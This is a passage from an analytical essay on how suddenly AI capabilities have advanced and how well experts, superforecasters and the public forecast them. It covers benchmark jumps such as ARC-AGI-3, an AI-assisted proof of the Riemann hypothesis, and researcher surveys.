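They also report that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This reflects the same gradual improvement, because their curve is so flat (*β* is −0.27) that doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. A model that improves by two points can therefore do equally well on tasks twice as long. With the invented *β* of −2 used earlier, a doubling would lower the success rate by about 15 points. A time horizon that doubles quickly can mean a wave or a tide,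 depending on the slope of the curve, and METR has found a much steeper slope on its software and research tasks than Mertens and colleagues found on theirs.

The MIT study is the broadest evidence available about ordinary work, but it rules out waves across whole occupations better than waves on single tasks. Each example went to only five models, so nobody could follow one task from failure to success. Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty, and averaging over thousands of them would smooth out sudden gains that came at different times, as in the earlier example of 200 abilities. GPT-4 also screened out work that looked out of reach for language models, which is the work where a wave would be most surprising.

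### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, does show something like a wave. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March as a test of how well AI copes with the unfamiliar. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trying things. People could solve every game. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) recounts that the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, and that every frontier model scored below 1%.

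At first, newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below March's best score. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5%. Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. The November scores are ARC Prize's results as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relayed them.

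| Model | Date, 2026 | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Around 1 June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% |

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a step change. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. In the setup that suited it best, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

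The size of the jump depends heavily on the scale. From late March to early July the best score rose by 7.3 points, or about 25 points a year. At that rate, the 55 points that Astra added in the next eight weeks amount to a discontinuity of two years. But raw percentages are a poor scale near zero. The S-curve behind the ECI implies that steady progress produces a steady rise in the log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) for a score *s*. By that measure the best score rose by 2.8 between March and July and by 3.0 between July and September, and the discontinuity shrinks to under two months. There are better reasons for using the log-odds scale, but an outsider in early June, with three months of scores around 1%, would have needed a lot of confidence in the theory to forecast 60% by September.

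*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They found that the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When they let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the older moves, its score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. So the people who knew the model best had evidence in July that it was much closer to human performance than the official table suggested, and they published it five weeks before Astra's result.

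Astra's score also rose with a setup of this kind, from 62.7% to 99.9%. Much of what looks like an abrupt change in a model can therefore come from the software around it, which a company can change quickly. This doesn't explain Astra's rise on the standard setup, which didn't allow such changes.

ARC-AGI-3 is also an unusual sample of AI progress. Its designers chose tasks that people found easy and models could not do, so the scores had to start near zero and had plenty of room to rise. The MIT researchers started from a list of jobs compiled without AI in mind. Unsurprisingly, the first method turns up waves more often than the second, just as AI Impacts found more jumps in technologies that people had nominated as examples of jumps.

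### A few months ahead of a fast trend

By the standard used for ships and explosives, none of these events comes close to being a substantial discontinuity, which starts at ten years.

| Event | Measure | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, late 2024 | ECI | About 16 months, in two steps |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's version of the ECI | About 5 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | About 7 months (3 to 13) |
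| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Under 2 months or about 2 years, depending on the scale |

In AI, however, ten years of progress is an enormous amount, 140 points on the ECI at 14 points a year. If every five points still doubled the time horizon, a ten-year jump would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 30,000 years. A one-year jump would multiply the horizon by seven, and a two-year jump by nearly fifty. Either could turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that finishes a project alone. The data show that AI has not made a ten-year jump, which hardly anyone feared. Jumps of a year or two remain quite possible, and one of about 16 months has already happened.

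They are also weak evidence about abilities that few tests cover. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), a summary of the MIT study, mentions findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects at a time when workers were accepting well over half of its answers to single tasks. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

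Learning on the job is the most important gap. People get better at their work by doing it, and an AI that could do the same might improve for months after its release without anyone training a new model. In 2026 Epoch built a test of this in which models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. As of July, Epoch had found little evidence that the models learned from their mistakes. A laboratory that solved this problem would have a system much closer to AGI. Yet the first working version might score no better than existing models on nearly every benchmark in the ECI, because those benchmarks test what a model can do before it has learned anything on the job.

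## The Riemann hypothesis: a breakthrough that forecasters had dated to 2035

Benchmark trends show how far a new model was ahead of earlier ones, but seldom what people had expected of it. Expectations are better recorded for the Riemann hypothesis, because forecasters were still predicting dates for a proof the week before one was published. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November 2026, along with a timeline of the work, which he had done with Claude.

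### The problem and its reputation

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part) and equals zero at infinitely many of them. The zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1 determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros have a real part of ½.

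If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. The formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026). The hypothesis limits the error for the numbers up to *x* to roughly √*x*, which is about a million when *x* is a trillion. This limit applies even to numbers far too large for anyone to check.

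In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians valued it partly because they thought known methods would not be enough to prove it. In a March 2026 interview quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, Terence Tao, widely considered the world's best mathematician, said he was pretty sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

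That reputation made the hypothesis a natural warning sign for AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. In a December 2024 post reprinted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Yudkowsky told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way now, because the news was bound to come eventually.

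### From May to November

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

The first real success came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. On 19 July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to attack the Jacobian conjecture, and the model found a counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. At the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results that an internal version of Astra had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances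 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Bloom ranked them above the May result.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They did not find a proof, but they raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2% by combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

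On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a different Millennium Problem. The company's internal system had proved that the speed of a fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, and ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. RTTNews' *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026) dates the solution to 5 September.

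Later that month OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It released the papers on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no total, and news reports gave different ones. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* reconciles most of them, listing 722 manuscripts in 372 families, with 377 results. Understanding AI's figure of 706 matches none of these. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) adds that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 families as fully solved. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

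The most important result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, called quasi-Riemann, which states that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a sliver. It limits the error in the count of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). For a trillion, that limit is about 32 billion, nearly as many as the primes themselves, so it becomes useful only for much larger numbers. But it already gives most of the consequences of the full hypothesis, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined familiar ideas.

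Alpöge's timeline, which he says Claude compiled, starts on the same day. The first entry is "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI's release. The last entry, on 16 November, is "GRH", the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The work therefore took 41 days and may have started from a competitor's published result.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers, but his calculus technique does not work for the whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had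 worked out.

Late on Sunday 15 November, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and eventually asked whether he could announce the result. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", but did not say what it was. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge published the next day.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but held back the written version, which was more than 250,000 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. Anyone with enough computing power could check Alpöge's files, whereas the Wright brothers had waited more than four years for general acceptance.

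### What people had forecast

| Forecaster | When | What the forecast covered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Schwartz | December 2024 | A proof by the end of 2026 | Bet on it at even odds |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | Date of a proof | 2040s |
| Terence Tao | Mid-October 2026 | A proof by people working with AI | "Maybe 2050" |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Any further Millennium Problem solved by the end of the year | 10% |
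| Metaculus | Mid-November 2026 | Date of a proof | About 2035 |
| Claude | November 2026 | A proof within 40 days | 0.05% |

Mowshowitz thinks the Metaculus dates are slightly unfair to forecasters, because many users don't keep their predictions up to date. He assumes their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

Tao made his remark ten days after the quasi-Riemann result, so it was not based on outdated information. Its meaning differs between reports. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes Tao as suggesting that people and AI might prove the hypothesis *by* 2050. A proof in 2026 is consistent with that, so the forecast was bad only if 2050 was his best guess.

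The superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute did better than the others. They gave a 10% chance that any of the remaining Millennium Problems would be solved, so they must have given the Riemann hypothesis alone less than that. But a single outcome can't show that their 10% was wrong, just as it couldn't for Fermi's 10%. If they made this forecast in October, with about three months of the year left, and thought the rate would stay constant, they expected an even chance of another solution within 20 months.

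Claude's forecast was the worst. It gave a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance were 0.05% in every 40-day period, the hypothesis would have an even chance of remaining unresolved for another 150 years. By the same calculation, the Metaculus date of 2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% every 40 days, which is above Claude's upper limit. When Claude reviewed its answer, it identified its biggest error as not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

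A few people did expect it. Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on a bet made 17 months before AI solved its first fairly well-known problem. Mowshowitz says Litt could easily have hedged at those odds, which suggests that few people shared Schwartz's view. In July another person posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day that the checkers confirmed the real proof. The date was probably luck, because in the same story the proof fits in a tweet and Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February.

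### A jump for mathematics and a steep climb for AI

For mathematics, this was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than a third of the zeros lie on the line, and by 2020 other mathematicians had raised the figure to 41.6%, a gain of about 0.18 percentage points a year. At that pace, the 25.6 points Claude added in August equal 142 years of progress, or about 136 after subtracting the six years since 2020. A trend drawn through two points is rough, but even if the true pace were five times faster, the jump would still be more than 20 years. Alpöge's proof covered all the remaining zeros three months later.

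AI's own record looks more like a steep climb. From May onwards, hardly two months passed without a major result, and experts judged several of the later ones more important than the earlier ones. Nobody has a scale for the difficulty of open problems, so we can't calculate whether the last step was above the trend. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

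Proofs also make progress look more sudden than it is, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave about strict scoring. An argument with one gap does not count as a proof, so a model that gets steadily better at long arguments will fail at a famous problem until it suddenly succeeds. In August, all of Claude's ideas for the full hypothesis failed, and an insider who counted only finished proofs would have seen no progress on it.

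The forecasters were slow to follow the climb. Between July and mid-November, the Metaculus date moved 5 to 14 years earlier, from the 2040s to about 2035. Anyone who expected it to keep moving at that rate would have predicted a proof between January and June 2027. Forecasts shouldn't drift predictably like this, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier should do so now. A run of unexpected news can push good forecasts in one direction, but this news had been arriving every few weeks since May.

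The forecasters did have reasons for caution. OpenAI's model had found nothing to publish on nine out of ten problems it was given. The quasi-Riemann proof suggested that AI was very good at combining known ideas, while most experts thought the full hypothesis needed new ones. But Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that no one had ever imagined proving quasi-Riemann without also proving the full hypothesis. A forecaster who took that seriously on 8 October should have wondered whether the full proof was close.

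### What insiders knew

For the 45 days before publication, at least one person at Anthropic had information that would have changed almost anyone's forecast, and its chief executive also knew for the last five days. That secrecy explains why forecasters were still saying 2035 in mid-November, but not why they said the 2040s in July, before Alpöge's timeline began.

Insiders were surprised as well. In August, Anthropic had seen everything its unreleased model could do with the problem and still did not think it had found a route to a proof. Alpöge was better placed than anyone to see the proof coming, but he seems to have had only a few weeks' notice. He had planned for it since his student days, and in 2014 he told Turkish television that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yet he wrote that Claude's progress left him "in awe", and that the argument contained far more mathematics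 than he had imagined it would need.

Some outsiders could anticipate the next result. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall", and OpenAI started its own attempt because of a rumour. But even experts missed relevant work. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. He had shared it privately with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but the public learned of it only hours afterwards. Masullo considers the draft far from ready. If it holds up, people were much closer to a proof without AI than the forecasters had thought.

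### The swing on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, forecasters may have overcorrected. Another Millennium Problem, P versus NP, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week, traders on betting markets raised the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. They also put the chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, at 16%. If that rate held, the chance would reach about 85% by the end of 2027, so traders thought a solution was especially likely in the next few weeks. That makes sense if they suspected that a laboratory already had a proof. Mowshowitz thought the original 5% was too low and the 16% too high.

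Traders could have raised the odds on P versus NP earlier. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits on how well computers can solve certain very hard problems and is closer to P versus NP than the Riemann hypothesis is. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The result had been public for more than six weeks when the odds jumped. It doesn't settle P versus NP, which was still open in early December.

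### Two readings for AGI

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that people can test definitively, including improving AI's ability to build AI. He compares the announcement to a private company revealing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the process that produced it may be able to enrich uranium further.

Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

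The disagreement is largely about how much other work resembles a proof. Lean checks definitively whether each step is valid, so Claude could build an argument of 17 million lines that no person had read. No comparable check exists for a wedding plan or a business strategy, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. AI research falls in between, because a computer can measure whether a change improves a model, but each test may require an expensive training run. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI will speed up AI research than that it will soon do nearly all intellectual work.

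It also matters whether Claude came up with new concepts, since many researchers expected a proof to require a new theory. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from quasi-Riemann. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Alpöge chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone.

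This case shows that respected forecasters can be wrong by eight years about when a famous, clearly defined problem will be solved, even a week before the solution and after six months of public warnings. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because the case attracts attention for the same reason as Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, which is that the forecasts failed.

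## What experts, forecasters and the public predicted, and how they did

The Riemann hypothesis is a single case. To learn how often people misjudge AI, and in which direction, we need groups that made many forecasts, including some where AI did worse than they expected.

### Forty-five years or a hundred and twenty-two

The longest record comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years.

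Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Respondents also expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. The first group's date for machines outdoing people at everything, including AI research, was therefore decades earlier than the dates given for automating the AI researcher's job.

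The gap appeared again when the survey was repeated in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests possible causes. Respondents may have taken the question about occupations to include physical work, or to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines. They had also just thought about truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made full automation seem harder. But the researchers say they don't know the reason.

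They found a second wording effect. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. Answers in the first format put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and answers in the second put them 34 years away.

The forecast also depends on how researchers combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. If half the respondents give a 90% chance of success within 20 years and the other half give 10%, the average is 50%, which none of them predicted.

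Most respondents seem to have had no settled estimate and to have based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind. That supports Yudkowsky's premise that few dates for AGI rest on a model of progress. A single survey date is therefore weak evidence, though changes between rounds that use the same wording are more informative.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
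| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060. The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. Without surprises, an expected wait shrinks by at most about a year every year. The researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so they had been surprised.

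Between 2022 and 2023, their predicted dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of those dates moved later. If respondents had based the general date on their judgements about tasks, it would probably not have moved by 13 years, so a change in the mood of the field explains the figures better.

These surveys mostly measure outsiders' opinions. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the frontier companies, because the survey drew its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

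### Go and school mathematics

The experts in the 2016 survey also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these after ChatGPT appeared and judged that the experts had been "just right" overall. AI was writing high-school essays by 2022, four years earlier than they predicted, but it still could not fold laundry.

Progress in computer Go had surprised people before that survey. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional on even terms, though he said he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about eight years ahead of Coulom's guess. Lee had studied the October games and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but the program had improved in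 the five months since then, and he lost 4–1.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best published score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. Google reported 50.3% in the last days of June 2022.

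In log-odds, the score rose almost four times as much as the forecasters had expected, so the choice of scale doesn't explain their error. They also predicted too low a score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, but too high a score on a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand deliberate tampering. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier forecasting tournament, where forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

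### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity, with some questions about the near future. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

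| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

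Yudkowsky had also put the chance of AI winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano had settled on 8%, close to the experts' figure. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

All four forecasts missed by 84 to 98 percentage points, but comparing their probabilities as ratios separates them better. Yudkowsky gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did and seven times what the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano on questions of this kind. That change is modest and only loosely related to whether AI progress jumps. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, which both systems failed to solve.

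### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Todd (2026) compares some of their forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AGI, is a member of the panel and was more optimistic than most other members.

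| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most said less) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; most said less) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

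According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He says he and most of the others were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet.

The largest error was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Problem, in about 2054. That was roughly four years later than the previous year's answer, although AI had improved a great deal in between. In September 2026, 28 years before that date, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd says formal validation may take several years. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

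One of the panel's errors was fairly clearly due to timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions, made between 20 April and 11 May, of the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the forecasting period ended, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

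Until mid-2024, METR's 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months, and since then it has doubled about every four. Over the 8.4 months that remained in 2026, the old pace would take 1.5 hours to

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

and the new one to 6.4 hours. The experts' median therefore matches a trend that had ended almost two years earlier. They may have reached it by another route, perhaps because they expected progress to slow. Todd says many of his own early forecasts were too low for a similar reason, because he placed them halfway between the old trend and the new one. His estimate for this question was 6 hours.

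Some outsiders did follow the faster trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions from 421 people, mostly junior, half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against an actual 80.9%). Their worst errors were about revenue and public opinion rather than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

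Yudkowsky asked his panel to name the least impressive thing that AI will not do soon, a question few people answer. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one forecaster's attempt. The easiest item on the forecaster's list was playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, about as well as a typical ten-year-old with little outside help. The forecaster predicted that AI would not do this by the end of the year. In June Claude Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, and the forecaster now counts the prediction as wrong.

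### Promises that came to nothing

For most of the field's history, the famous wrong predictions were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, insiders who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they could not do so by 1985.

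An ordinary audience did better in a 1972 poll described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Most participants at a London lecture series thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and by most definitions it had not arrived by 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

Self-driving cars are the best recent example. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis on the road during 2020. By the end of 2020, Google's sister company Waymo was offering driverless rides to the public only around Phoenix, Arizona. Cars had driven themselves impressively in demonstrations since the 2000s, but a commercial service also has to handle rare events, and learning to do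 that was almost all of the remaining work.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps score of prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as correct. The four failures were all predictions that something would happen sooner than it did:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
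- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

One success in five is a poor record, but the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find. That favors bold ones, just as stories about inventors favor gloomy remarks like Wilbur Wright's. Some of the failures were also worse than others. Radiologists still have jobs, but programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents in December 2025, so Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce was late by weeks or by much longer, depending on what counts as joining. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, so Amodei's forecast was late but not absurd, at least for his own company.

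### Better informed, or more optimistic?

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. In his view, things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. If he's right, they have been more reliable than the published researchers, whose predicted dates for progress in mathematics were wrong by decades.

But somebody who always expects fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast, as it was during Todd's 18 months. The company leaders also had to attract investors, which gave them an incentive to predict early dates. To distinguish knowledge from optimism, we need forecasts on questions where progress turned out to be slow.

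The 2022 tournament also included questions about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, but were closer to the truth only in AI. This suggests that specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and that in AI this has recently made their forecasts more accurate than those of superforecasters. It doesn't show that the AI experts were merely optimistic, because the climate experts were different people.

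People may also enter a field because they already expect it to succeed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI. This group was the most willing to take part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

If a company leader's predictions always came true a year late, a listener could add a year and get an accurate forecast. Delays that vary widely are more damaging because nobody can correct for them. Amodei's and Altman's delays may be steady, while the delays in Musk's promises about cars seem to vary widely. Five settled predictions and Todd's rule of thumb are too little evidence to say which pattern is typical. A proper test would record many predictions by insiders in advance, on slow-moving questions as well as fast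 ones, and compare them with a simple extension of the public trend.

### How the dates moved in 2026

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin tells this story in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* as an example of a wider change in opinion. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

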